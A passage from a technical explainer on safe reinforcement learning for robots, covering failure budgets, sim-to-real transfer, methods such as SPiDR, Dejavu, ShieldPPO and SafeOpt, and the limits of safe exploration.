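$$\Pr\big[c(s_t, a_t) \le \xi\big] = 1 \quad \text{for every } t .$$

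Limits enforced at each step suit quantities such as motor torque, speed and distance from a person. They can fail when danger builds up over time. A car heading for a wall at 50 km/h from one metre away has not hit it yet, but is certain to. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), written by the developers of a method that enforces such limits, gives the example of an animal that evades every predator from moment to moment until the pack has trapped it. In their air hockey simulation, the robot still slightly exceeded its limits because a digital controller acts at intervals rather than continuously.

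A *bound on the probability of failure* limits the chance that an episode contains any failure at all:

$$\Pr\big[s_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t\big] \le \delta .$$

Here $\Phi$ can be any set of unsafe states, including ones the robot can leave. If a drone enters a keep-out zone in one episode out of 100 and stays there for 50 steps, each with a cost of 1, its expected cost is 0.5 per episode, but its probability of failure is only 0.01. Without a discount, the expected cost is never smaller than the probability of failure, so limiting the cost to 0.05 also keeps the probability at or below 0.05. The two are equal if every episode ends at the first failure.

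Discounting weakens the connection, and Mestres and colleagues derive a formula for how much. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and episodes of 500 steps, as in their humanoid simulation, an expected-cost limit meant to keep the probability of failure below 1 per cent guarantees only that it is below about 30 per cent. They still used a discounted cost, because it worked better in practice, and training directly on the probability bound tended to stall.

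A *cap on the total* requires that $F \le B$ over the whole learning phase, where $B$ is the largest number of failures the team will accept.

| Limit | Example | Falls allowed in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | An average of 0.05 falls per episode | About 500 |
| Limit at every step | The body never leans more than 20 degrees | None, if the robot cannot fall without leaning further |
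| Probability of failure | A 5 per cent chance that an episode contains a fall | About 500 episodes with at least one fall |
| Cap on the total | 20 falls in the learning phase | 20 |

An average of 0.05 falls per episode sounds strict, but over 10,000 episodes it permits

$$0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 500$$

falls. Even this assumes that every policy used during training meets the limit, whereas the constrained problem requires it only of the policy that solves the problem. If the robot fell in 30 per cent of its first 1,000 episodes and 5 per cent of the other 9,000, it would fall 750 times, and the finished policy could still satisfy the limit.

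Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim to be safe once learning has converged from those that aim to guarantee safety during training too. Algorithms that limit expected cost are usually of the first kind, and their survey lists no theoretical safety guarantee for several of the best-known ones. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies stricter problems, in which the limit must hold with certainty even during training.

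Checking a limit during training also uses up episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm keeps every intermediate policy close to the limit with high probability if it runs enough episodes before each update. With costs between −1 and 1, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error per update, their formula requires at least 8,500 episodes per update. At 0.05 falls per episode, a real robot would fall more than 400 times before its first policy update. Mestres and colleagues trained in a simulator, and even there ran fewer episodes than the formula requires.

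A cap is easier to check, because the team only has to count failures. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total cost of an episode is equivalent to a limit at every step, if no step may cost more than what remains of the total. The same method works across episodes. A robot with a cap of 20 falls that has fallen 15 times has five left, and the team can reduce exploration as that number shrinks and stop learning when it reaches zero.

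### From a repair budget to a cap

A cap should follow from what the team can afford to lose. Suppose that a robot needs a repair after every $m$ falls. Each fall takes $r$ minutes to reset, and each repair takes $h$ minutes and costs $k$ dollars. If the team can spare $H$ minutes and $M$ dollars, its cap is

$$B = \min\left(\frac{H}{r + h/m},\ \frac{mM}{k},\ B_{\text{spare}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{spare}}$ is the number of falls that its stock of robots is likely to survive.

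*ToddlerBot* reports up to seven falls before a breakage, so $m$ is at most 7. A repair takes 21 minutes of 3D printing and 14 of assembly, so $h = 35$. *Teaching Reinforcement Learning and Humanoid Robotics to High-School Students* (2026) prices the parts for a whole robot at under $6,000. The other figures here are invented.

- **Time.** The laboratory has the robot for 40 hours and needs 30 of them for learning, which leaves 600 minutes. If a reset takes one minute, each fall uses $1 + 35/7 = 6$ minutes on average, so there is time for 100 falls.
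- **Money.** At $50 per repair, a budget of $500 pays for ten repairs, or 70 falls.
- **Spare robots.** One fall in 200 wrecks the robot beyond repair, and the laboratory wants a 90 per cent chance of finishing. With no spare robot it can accept 21 falls, since $0.995^{21} \approx 0.90$. With one spare it can lose a robot and continue, which raises the number to 106.

The cap is 21 falls without a spare and 70 with one. A second spare would not raise it further, because the repair money would still run out after 70 falls.

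These numbers are probably too generous. The robot withstood at most seven falls, and that was while stepping in place with a finished policy, which moves less wildly than one that has just started learning. If the robot needed a repair after every four falls, the budget would cover only 40 falls.

A cap of 70 falls over 10,000 episodes averages 0.007 per episode, about a seventh of the 0.05 in the earlier example. But the falls will not be spread evenly. A robot that falls in half of its first hundred episodes has already used 50 of the 70. For a full-size humanoid that a single fall can disable, the cap may be only one or two, far too few for a policy that learns from scratch.

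Injuries should be left out of this calculation because the only acceptable number is zero. Counting them cannot enforce that limit, since the count changes only after someone is hurt. Protection has to come from barriers and from speed and force limits that hold whatever the policy does.

### Standards and law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers machinery, including machines that go on learning. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in a risk assessment and prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during the machine's "learning phase". A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. If a safety component relies on self-evolving machine learning, a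 third party must assess it, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The regulation also requires designers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, or to fit guards or protective devices where a risk remains. It exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so it will not apply to many learning experiments. For industrial robots, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) covers contact limits in an informative annex, which is guidance rather than a requirement. The annex distinguishes contact that clamps part of the body from contact that only pushes it away. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad or padded surfaces, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The standard does not cover consumer robots or service robots to which the public has access.

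## Training in simulation first and testing the result before it runs on the robot

A humanoid that is allowed only one or two falls cannot learn to walk from scratch on hardware. The usual solution is to train the policy in a simulator, where it can fall, and put only the finished version on the robot. If nobody updates the policy afterwards, there are no hardware failures during learning, even if the simulated robot fell thousands of times.

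Training in simulation keeps the number of learning-phase failures on hardware at zero only if the first transfer works. If a team transfers a policy, watches the robot fall three times, corrects the friction in the simulator and trains again, those falls count as learning-phase failures on hardware because the policy was still changing. Ten such rounds would produce 30 failures, even though every update took place in the simulator.

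### What simulation leaves

Exploring in simulation puts no hardware at risk, but simulators differ from reality, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. The learning algorithm keeps whatever earns the most simulated reward, including movements that work only because of an error in the simulator. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) proves with a five-state example that the best policy in simulation can be useless in reality. In the example, the shortest simulated path to the goal runs through a state from which the real machine cannot recover. Similarly, a quadruped whose simulated legs never break might learn to jump off a high ledge to save time.

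A policy trained in simulation can succeed at its task on the robot and still be less safe than it was in simulation. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that a robot arm may put objects in the right place while exceeding its force limits, or avoid collisions while losing the margin it needs to recover from a disturbance. According to *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, earlier work made transfer safe only when the new environment kept the same safety-related dynamics, a condition real robots seldom meet.

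*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a drone policy on 100 trajectories in a more detailed simulator than the one it had learned in. The drone tracked its target speed about as well as before, but the average deepest incursion into an obstacle's zone rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles during training to absorb such errors. A real drone then flew ten of the test cases with no incursions. That is encouraging, but ten flights are weak evidence, because a drone that strayed into an obstacle's zone on one flight in five would still complete ten clean flights about 11 per cent of the time.

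### Crashing on purpose

Simulated crashes do no damage, so a team can arrange for more of them. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) trained a simulated car to reach a target while avoiding the boundaries and another car that moved at random. The car earned one point for reaching the target and lost one for a collision. It still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. Ferguson and Law suspected that the network was forgetting what led to crashes as crashes became rarer.

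They therefore saved the starting state of every episode. If an episode ended with a negative reward, they added its starting state to a "catastrophe buffer". Each later episode had a fixed probability of starting from a state in the buffer. The car drove more cautiously, but its average reward per episode did not improve.

Average reward cannot show whether the replay made the car safer, but a count of crashes before and after would have. Before replay, a car could reach the target in 90 per cent of episodes and crash in the other 10, for an average of 0.8 points. If it then reached the target in 85 per cent, crashed in 5 and ran out of time in 10, the average would still be 0.8, with half as many crashes.

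### Domain randomisation

The friction, masses and motor strengths in a simulator are estimates. Domain randomisation repeatedly draws new values for them during training so that the policy learns to work across a range of robots and floors, in the hope that the real ones fall within it. Ferguson and Law drew a simulated car's steering and throttle sensitivities from ranges in which the highest value was ten times the lowest, and added noise to the policy's observations. They report that the policy then performed well on a 1:12 scale model car without further training.

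One policy can suit such different cars if it has a memory. In a smaller simulated experiment by Ferguson and Law, a network had to accelerate an object towards a target and stop it there. The object's drag and response to the controls changed with every episode, and it could not turn back if it overshot. A network that used only the current position could not infer the object's speed. With two time steps of history, the network could infer the speed, but the object often overshot. With four or more, the object reached the target in over 95 per cent of episodes, because the network could also infer how the object responded to the controls.

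Training on a wide range of simulated conditions tends to make a policy robust but inefficient, since it has to allow for conditions the robot may never meet, such as slippery floors. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that starts from measured real-world values, then widens or narrows each range according to how well the policy performs at the limits of that range.

Randomisation can also hide a danger in an average. With a safety limit $d$, the usual requirement is

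$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big] \le d ,$$

where $\xi$ stands for one set of random physical values and $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost in that version of the simulator. Suppose the limit is 0.05 falls per episode and there are ten simulated floors. The policy falls in 1 per cent of episodes on nine of them and in 32 per cent on the tenth, which is wet. The average is 0.041, so the policy passes. If the real floor is wet, the robot will fall in about a third of its episodes.

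### A penalty where the simulators disagree

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a warning signal to domain randomisation. At each step, one simulator moves the robot as usual. Several others, each with its own physical values, predict where the same action would lead. If the predictions differ widely, the outcome depends on details that nobody knows about the real robot, and SPiDR charges the policy extra for going there. The cost becomes

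$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a), \qquad v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j}, \dots, s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is simulator $i$'s prediction for the $j$-th number in the next state, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose four simulators predict a car's speed after a gentle turn as 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, a variance of 0.005. After a sharp turn they predict 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0, a variance of 0.45. The penalty for the sharp turn is 90 times as large, even if no simulated car crashed. In a recording of a quadruped, As and colleagues found that disagreement spiked when the robot stumbled or flipped.

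They derive the penalty from an upper bound on the real cost:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big] + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat p_\xi, p^{*})\big].$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the simulator's prediction and what the real robot would do, averaged over the situations the policy gets into, and $L_C$ measures how sharply future costs change with small changes in the state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large total error. As and colleagues prove that if the penalty is at least as large as the worst of these errors, a policy that meets the limit in simulation also meets it on the robot.

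Nobody can calculate $D$ without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. This substitution works if the real robot resembles the simulated ones. If every version of the simulator omits the same effect, such as play in a worn joint, their predictions may all be wrong in the same way, and the penalty will be close to zero. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) makes the more general point that this kind of transfer assumes a known bound on the simulator's error.

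To test SPiDR on hardware, As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then gave each one five trials on a remote-controlled race car or ten on a Unitree Go1, a commercial quadruped. SPiDR kept within the safety limit on both machines. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real machines. They also scored worse than SPiDR on the car's task, because the car drove faster and kept overshooting its target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without falling, whereas RAMU, a competing method run with its default settings, followed the commands in about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest.

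Eight extra simulators were enough to keep costs within the limit in three simulated walking and running tasks, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32. Choosing $\lambda$ is harder. If it is too small, the policy remains unsafe, and if it is too large, the policy avoids actions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

### Learning inside a learned simulator

Some teams without a good simulator train a neural network to act as one. Such a network, called a world model, learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several systems whose policies learn inside these models, including a planner for self-driving cars.

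*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method that uses a world model to avoid unsafe exploration altogether. DROPJ first trains the world model on recordings of past driving. A person then drives inside the model for a few minutes with the arrow keys, deliberately visiting unsafe states such as the grass beside the track. Next, the person watches pairs of short clips from these drives, chooses the better clip in each pair and states whether safety was the reason. A second network learns a reward from the answers.

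This reward gives safety more weight than speed. With one set of weights that Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest, the network should be 100 per cent confident in a clip that a person prefers for safety, but only 75 per cent confident in one preferred for another reason. When the network is undecided, at 50 per cent, a preference based on safety therefore has twice the effect. The finished system plans its driving by predicting the results of many random sequences of actions. It carries out the first few steps of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, then plans again.

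All the exploration happens inside the model, so the car visits no unsafe states while it learns. But the model needs recorded examples of danger to predict it, so Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle gently hitting foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. A fair comparison with other methods would count these failures, even if they happened years earlier. This study involved no physical vehicle, because its "real-world" recordings came from a car-racing video game.

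*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows that a simulator learned from data without falls can fail to predict them. It rebuilt a world model for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 10,000 rows of recordings with no falls. The resulting models predicted held-out recordings accurately. When policies trained inside them, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes (about one) ended in a fall. With the same policies, the robot fell in all 80 episodes of a test in a physics simulator.

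Even with the correct history, the models also predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12 per cent of the cases where one was coming. The failed policies had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recordings than those of the original developers' policy, and there the model's overly optimistic predictions went uncorrected. A version with five prediction networks trained on the same data had the opposite fault and predicted a fall in every episode by about the 17th step. Accuracy on recordings of good walking is therefore no evidence that a model is suitable for training a policy.

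### Adapting the policy after transfer

A policy trained to work on a wide range of floors will not be the best one for the floor the robot runs on. The policy can keep learning after transfer to the robot, but failures on hardware then count as failures during learning again.

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) handles the two stages differently. The task is for a KUKA robot arm to reach a target and hold its position using two joints. If either joint rotates past its limit, which is 150 degrees for one and 80 for the other, the episode ends and incurs a cost. The cost is higher if the episode ends early or far from the target.

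In simulation, the policy trains for 200 updates of 64 episodes each, or 12,800 episodes, with stiffness and damping values that vary between 10 and 1,000. The algorithm changes the policy only to reduce cost when the expected cost is well above a limit, and only to increase reward when it is well below. Near the limit, the algorithm makes both changes, and if they conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other.

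The second stage can take place on the real arm, with two precautions. The cost limit drops to a tenth of its earlier value, to discourage risky exploration. A penalty also discourages the policy from forgetting what it learned in simulation:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \tilde\theta_i)^2 .$$

Here $\tilde\theta_i$ is the value of one of the network's parameters at the end of simulation, $\theta_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ estimates how much the policy's behaviour depended on it. Parameters with a small $F_i$ can change freely. Josifovski and colleagues report that the policy adapted to the new conditions with little safety risk and without losing its general ability.

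The adaptation takes only 100 episodes of up to ten seconds for each target, or at most about 17 minutes of movement. The test is also gentle, because the joints cannot turn faster than 20 degrees per second. At that speed, the robot needs at least four seconds to move from its starting position to even the tighter limit, whereas a walking robot can fall in a fraction of that time. Exceeding the limit only stops the episode.

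According to As and colleagues, SafeAPT (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) trains a collection of policies in simulation, then uses data from the real robot to find one that is both safe and effective. It searches with safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses the trials so far to predict how untried policies would behave and picks the next one from those predicted to be safe. If an unsafe policy is wrongly predicted to be safe, the failure still happens on the robot. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proposes adjusting how much risk the policy takes while the robot is in use. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* goes further and uses the simulator-trained policy as a safe starting point for full online learning.

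### Testing a candidate without running it

A team can test a new policy over many scenarios before the robot runs it, to help judge whether it is safe. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) trains a policy on increasingly hard scenarios and verifies it statistically over each wider range, so the policy comes with a stated set of conditions under which it passed. If the scenarios are simulated, though, the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

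Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose Dejavu, which uses real data to test a new policy without running it on the robot. The robot already has a safe baseline policy, $\pi$, and a team has trained a candidate replacement, $\tilde\pi$, in a simulator. Dejavu estimates the candidate's cost from recordings of the robot running the baseline. If the candidate passes, it becomes the next baseline.

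A policy is "safe" here if its expected discounted cost per episode, $J_C$, is at most a limit $\ell$, so a "safe" policy can still fail occasionally.

**Importance weights.** Both policies choose actions at random, with different probabilities. Suppose a robot often approaches a kerb. The baseline slows down 50 per cent of the time, and the candidate would slow down 80 per cent of the time. The robot never trips when it slows down, and it trips 20 per cent of the time when it does not. In 1,000 recorded approaches, the baseline keeps its speed 500 times and trips about 100 times.

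The candidate would keep its speed only $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ times as often, so each recorded trip counts as 0.4 of a trip. The 100 trips become 40, or 4 per cent of approaches, which equals the candidate's true rate of $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ even though the candidate has never controlled the robot. Errors in the simulator do not affect the estimate because the data on how often keeping speed led to a trip came from the real robot and the real kerb.

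Over a whole episode, the weights multiply:

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad J_C(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_c^{\,t}\,\rho_{0:t}\,c_t\right].$$

The product can grow very quickly. If the candidate is 10 per cent more likely than the baseline to take each recorded action, the weight after 50 steps is

$$1.1^{50} \approx 117 .$$

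A single failure at that point would count as 117 failures, and the estimate for hundreds of episodes could depend on one or two of them. With a weight of 1.02 per step, the product is only about 2.7. Tangri and Calliess therefore subtract points during training when the candidate's choices differ from the baseline's. This keeps the weights manageable, but the robot can improve only a little at a time, with a separate test for each improvement.

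They also cap the product at about 2.72, because the next part of the test needs the weighted cost to have a known maximum.

**An upper confidence bound.** An estimate can be low by luck, so Dejavu calculates a value that the true cost is unlikely to exceed. The method resembles a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets, episode after episode, that the average cost is below some value $m$. Let $Y_n$ be the weighted cost of episode $n$, with both $Y_n$ and $m$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The gambler's money after that episode is

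$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big),$$

where $\lambda_n$ is the size of the bet. The money grows after cheap episodes and shrinks after expensive ones. If the true average is $m$ or more, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ dollars is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.0375$, the target is about $27. Once the gambler reaches it, Dejavu rules out an average as high as $m$. The upper bound, $U_n$, is the highest average that the data have not ruled out.

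**The promotion rule.** The candidate replaces the baseline if

$$U_n(\tilde\pi) + c_{>H} \le \ell ,$$

where $c_{>H}$ allows for costs after the recording ends. Because the guarantee covers every moment at once, the team can check after each new batch of episodes and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Repeated checks with an ordinary confidence interval would give a bad candidate extra chances to pass by luck.

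Showing that a candidate is safe with this test takes a lot of data. In one of the benchmarks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit is 5, but the weighted cost of one episode can in principle reach about 272. Even if every recorded episode had zero cost, the gambler's money would grow by less than 1 per cent per episode and take about 350 episodes to reach $27. A real robot making 50 decisions per second would have to move for about two hours to complete those episodes. If the candidate's true cost were 4, the formula that Tangri and Calliess derive gives an average of at least 1,750 episodes. They allow only 1,024 new episodes per test, so a safe candidate close to the limit will often fail.

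A poor simulator produces candidates whose real costs are closer to the limit or above it, so more tests fail and each success takes longer. It does not weaken the guarantee.

### An error budget for the robot's lifetime

A robot that improves repeatedly needs many tests. If each has a 3.75 per cent chance of approving an unsafe policy, the guarantee becomes worthless after 27 tests, because the chances then add up to more than 100 per cent. Dejavu instead has a lifetime budget, $\alpha = 0.075$, that all the tests share. In the simplest schedule, test $k$, counting from zero, gets

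$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.075}{(k+1)(k+2)} .$$

| Test | Share of the budget | Chance of approving an unsafe policy, at most | Money the gambler needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0.0375 | $27 |
| Second | 1/6 | 0.0125 | $80 |
| Third | 1/12 | 0.00625 | $160 |

The shares add up to one however many tests there are, so the total never exceeds 0.075. Each later test needs stronger evidence, but the requirement grows slowly. With the same zero-cost recordings, the third test would need about 545 episodes instead of 350.

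Dejavu uses a less wasteful schedule. When a candidate fails, the baseline stays the same, so the next candidate can use the same recordings. When a candidate passes, the share of the budget used for its test carries over to the next test. In a long run of successes, the level for each test settles at about 0.048 instead of shrinking towards zero.

Tangri and Calliess allow another 2.5 per cent chance that the first baseline was unsafe. Under their assumptions, the chance that the robot ever runs an unsafe policy is then at most 10 per cent.

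### Dejavu's benchmark results

All the experiments took place in simulation, and each of the three tasks used one simulator for training and another, with different physics, to stand in for the real world. A two-legged runner had to keep its speed below 3.21 metres per second, a small robot had to avoid hazard regions on the way to a goal, and an agent on a four-by-four grid had to avoid icy tiles. The training simulators were deliberately optimistic. In the grid task, for example, the agent's moves succeeded half the time in training but 30 to 40 per cent of the time in the stand-in world.

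Across 20 runs per task, Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee in all three tasks. CPO, an algorithm that learned directly in the stand-in world, earned the most reward but often ran policies that broke the cost limit. HCPI, an older test that also uses recordings of the baseline, was safe but allowed almost no improvement.

SPiDR was also safe, though it earned less reward than Dejavu. Tangri and Calliess count it as using no data from the stand-in world, but this total leaves out the trials they ran there to choose its penalty $\lambda$. They tried four or five values, with three runs each, and kept one that produced the fewest unsafe runs. On a physical robot, each trial would have meant running a policy that might be unsafe.

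Dejavu would need a lot of data if it were run on hardware. In the running task, it used an average of 9.57 million steps from the stand-in world, or about 53 hours of continuous running at 50 decisions per second. Even if the baseline never fell, wear could be a problem over that time.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that the cap on the weights never takes effect. When it does, recorded costs count for less than they should, so the test underestimates the candidate's cost. Tangri and Calliess measure this by the average weight after capping, which would be 1 if the cap had no effect. It was below 1 in all three tasks. They also derive the largest error that could result. If the loss were the same at every step, the figures would be as follows.

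| Task | Cost limit | Average weight left | Largest possible underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Reaching a goal | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Icy grid | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

In the running task, the error could be as large as four times the limit. It was probably much smaller, because the worst case requires all the lost weight to be on steps with the full cost, and the cap removes less weight from the early steps, which count most. Separate measurements of the approved policies also support the test. But the assumption behind the proof did not hold exactly, so the 10 per cent figure depends partly on those measurements.

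The baseline also has to give some probability to every action the candidate might take, because the recordings contain no evidence about actions the baseline never takes. Many working robots have controllers that are safe partly because they always respond to a situation in the same way. To use Dejavu, their operators would have to add random variation to those responses.

Dejavu also requires running the first policy before it can be approved. In the running and goal tasks, the first baseline came from a simulator, and Tangri and Calliess checked it with 256 episodes in the environment that stood in for the real world. On hardware, this would mean running a policy of unknown safety for 256 episodes, unless the team already had a controller it trusted.

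Finally, the test assumes that episodes are independent and that the robot does not change. A baseline recorded when the robot's feet were new is less useful for judging a candidate that will walk on worn ones, and a robot that works continuously has no separate episodes to compare. Tangri and Calliess leave both cases to future work.

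## Starting from a safe policy and exploring outward

Dejavu only approves policies that stay close to what the robot has already done. To improve further, a robot has to try actions it has no data on, some of which may be fatal. Without prior knowledge, no learner can guarantee both that it will never fail and that it will find the best policy.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a yard every day and passes a drain cover. It can walk around the cover, which takes ten extra seconds, or step on it. The cover may hold, in which case the best policy is to walk straight across, or it may give way, and the fall would destroy the robot. The robot's camera images and rewards are the same in both cases until it steps on the cover.

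Any learning algorithm therefore has the same probability, $q$, of ever stepping on the cover in either world. If the cover is weak, $q$ is the chance that the robot is lost. If it is strong, $1-q$ is the chance that the robot walks round it forever. So

$$\Pr(\text{destroyed} \mid \text{weak cover}) + \Pr(\text{never finds the best route} \mid \text{strong cover}) = 1 ,$$

and no algorithm can make both terms zero. More data from the rest of the yard would not help, because the rest of the yard is identical.

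Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a version of this for a machine that, in each of $T$ rounds, either runs an existing policy or abstains and earns zero. Every situation it meets is at a distance $T$ from the one it knows. In the good world the policy earns 1 point per round, and in the bad world it earns $1-LT$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which rewards can fall with distance. If both worlds are equally likely, a machine that ever runs the policy has an expected regret of at least $(LT-1)/2$, and one that never runs it has an expected regret of $T/2$. With $L=1$ and $T=1{,}000$, these are 499.5 and 500. Both grow linearly with $T$, so the average regret per round does not approach zero as $T$ increases.

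In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a learner certain to approach the best behaviour in any computable environment must keep trying everything. If it keeps encountering dangers, each with at least some fixed probability of destroying it, then given unlimited time it will either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach those dangers, which they call incapacitation. The proof assumes that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever. The definition of "best" is lenient because it compares the learner only with what is still possible from its current position, so a robot at the bottom of a drain can count as optimal.

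### Assumptions that break the tie

An assumption helps if it rules out one of the worlds, or lets the robot tell them apart without stepping on the cover.

Smoothness can do this. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, assume that a safety score $g$ changes by at most $L$ per metre, and that the team knows $L$. If measurements show that the score at a place $s'$ is at least $l(s')$, then another place $s$ is safe whenever

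$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert \ge h ,$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable score. With a lower bound of 10, a threshold of 2 and $L = 4$, everything within two metres is safe. The robot can go there, measure again and extend the safe area further. It also needs a place to start, because without one its first step would be a gamble.

An engineer can use a model with a known error bound to determine whether an action is safe before the robot tries it. If the model estimates that the drain cover can hold 200 kg, with an error of at most 50 kg, the cover can hold at least 150 kg, so a 60-kg robot can cross without a test.

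A helper who knows the yard can show the robot what to do. Plaut and colleagues assume such a mentor, whose policy need not be the best. Cohen and Hutter's team also proposes a learner, Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when the expected information gain is higher. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. But if the mentor always walks round the cover, Mentee is not guaranteed to find the shorter route.

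A safe baseline policy, such as the one in PI-SRL, gives the robot something to do when it is unsure. If the baseline is safer than the limit requires, the robot can also take some risks, though the baseline does not show it whether the cover is strong. Suppose the limit is an average of 0.05 falls per episode and the baseline averages 0.01. The robot could use a policy that falls once per episode in 4 per cent of episodes, use the baseline in the rest, and still average $0.96 \times 0.01 + 0.04 \times 1 \approx 0.05$. Liaw and Plaut note that many methods with a safe fallback rely on this kind of known margin, together with a limit on how bad one step can be. The margin does not help if a single fall destroys the robot.

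### Failing at most once in each way

A team that can make none of these assumptions could settle for never repeating a failure. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) presents ShieldPPO, which adds a table of catastrophic actions to the standard algorithm PPO. Whenever an action proves catastrophic, the algorithm stores the state and the action, and from then on it blocks that action in that state.

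The ShieldPPO experiments used a simulated grid, with no robot. An agent earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava, which appeared in about 6 per cent of episodes. The agent could not see the lava, only a code for the current arrangement, so it had to learn each lava tile separately. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. It was also the only one to converge reliably on the best policy. WCSAC, a risk-averse algorithm, made fewer mistakes only because it almost never moved.

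The table is easy to share. Ten agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables. A fleet of robots could benefit in the same way, since when one robot had an accident, the rest would learn to avoid it.

A robot with 300 distinct ways to fall could still fall 300 times without falling the same way twice. Shperberg and colleagues also make three assumptions that they describe as strong: the states are discrete, the table fits in memory, and the agent learns which action caused each catastrophe. A real robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so an exact table would almost never contain a match. The action that caused a catastrophe is also hard to identify. If a car brakes too late and hits a wall, blocking its last action before the impact will not prevent the next crash.

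### SafeOpt: tuning a few numbers safely

By 2015, robots were already exploring outward from a safe start, but only to adjust a handful of settings. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used an algorithm called SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor. The algorithm started from a safe controller that flew poorly and improved it without human intervention.

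SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the performance $\mu(x)$ of each untried setting $x$, along with an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ that grows with distance from the settings already tried. It tests a setting only if

$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge h ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the level of caution. Suppose that $h = 50$ and $\beta = 2$. A setting close to the start, with a prediction of 70 and an uncertainty of 8, has a lower bound of 54 and passes. A distant one, with a prediction of 90 and an uncertainty of 25, has a lower bound of 40 and fails, even though it looks better. After a few tests nearby, its uncertainty may fall below 20, and then it passes.

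This rule is called *pessimism under uncertainty*. Where the robot lacks data, the algorithm assumes the worst outcome that its existing data allow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that common exploration methods instead act at random or treat the unexplored as promising, and so make no attempt to avoid danger.

In the 2015 experiments, "safe" meant that performance stayed above a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) adds separate safety constraints, since a drone that follows its path well may still fly too fast. The approach suits policies with only a few parameters, not neural networks with thousands.

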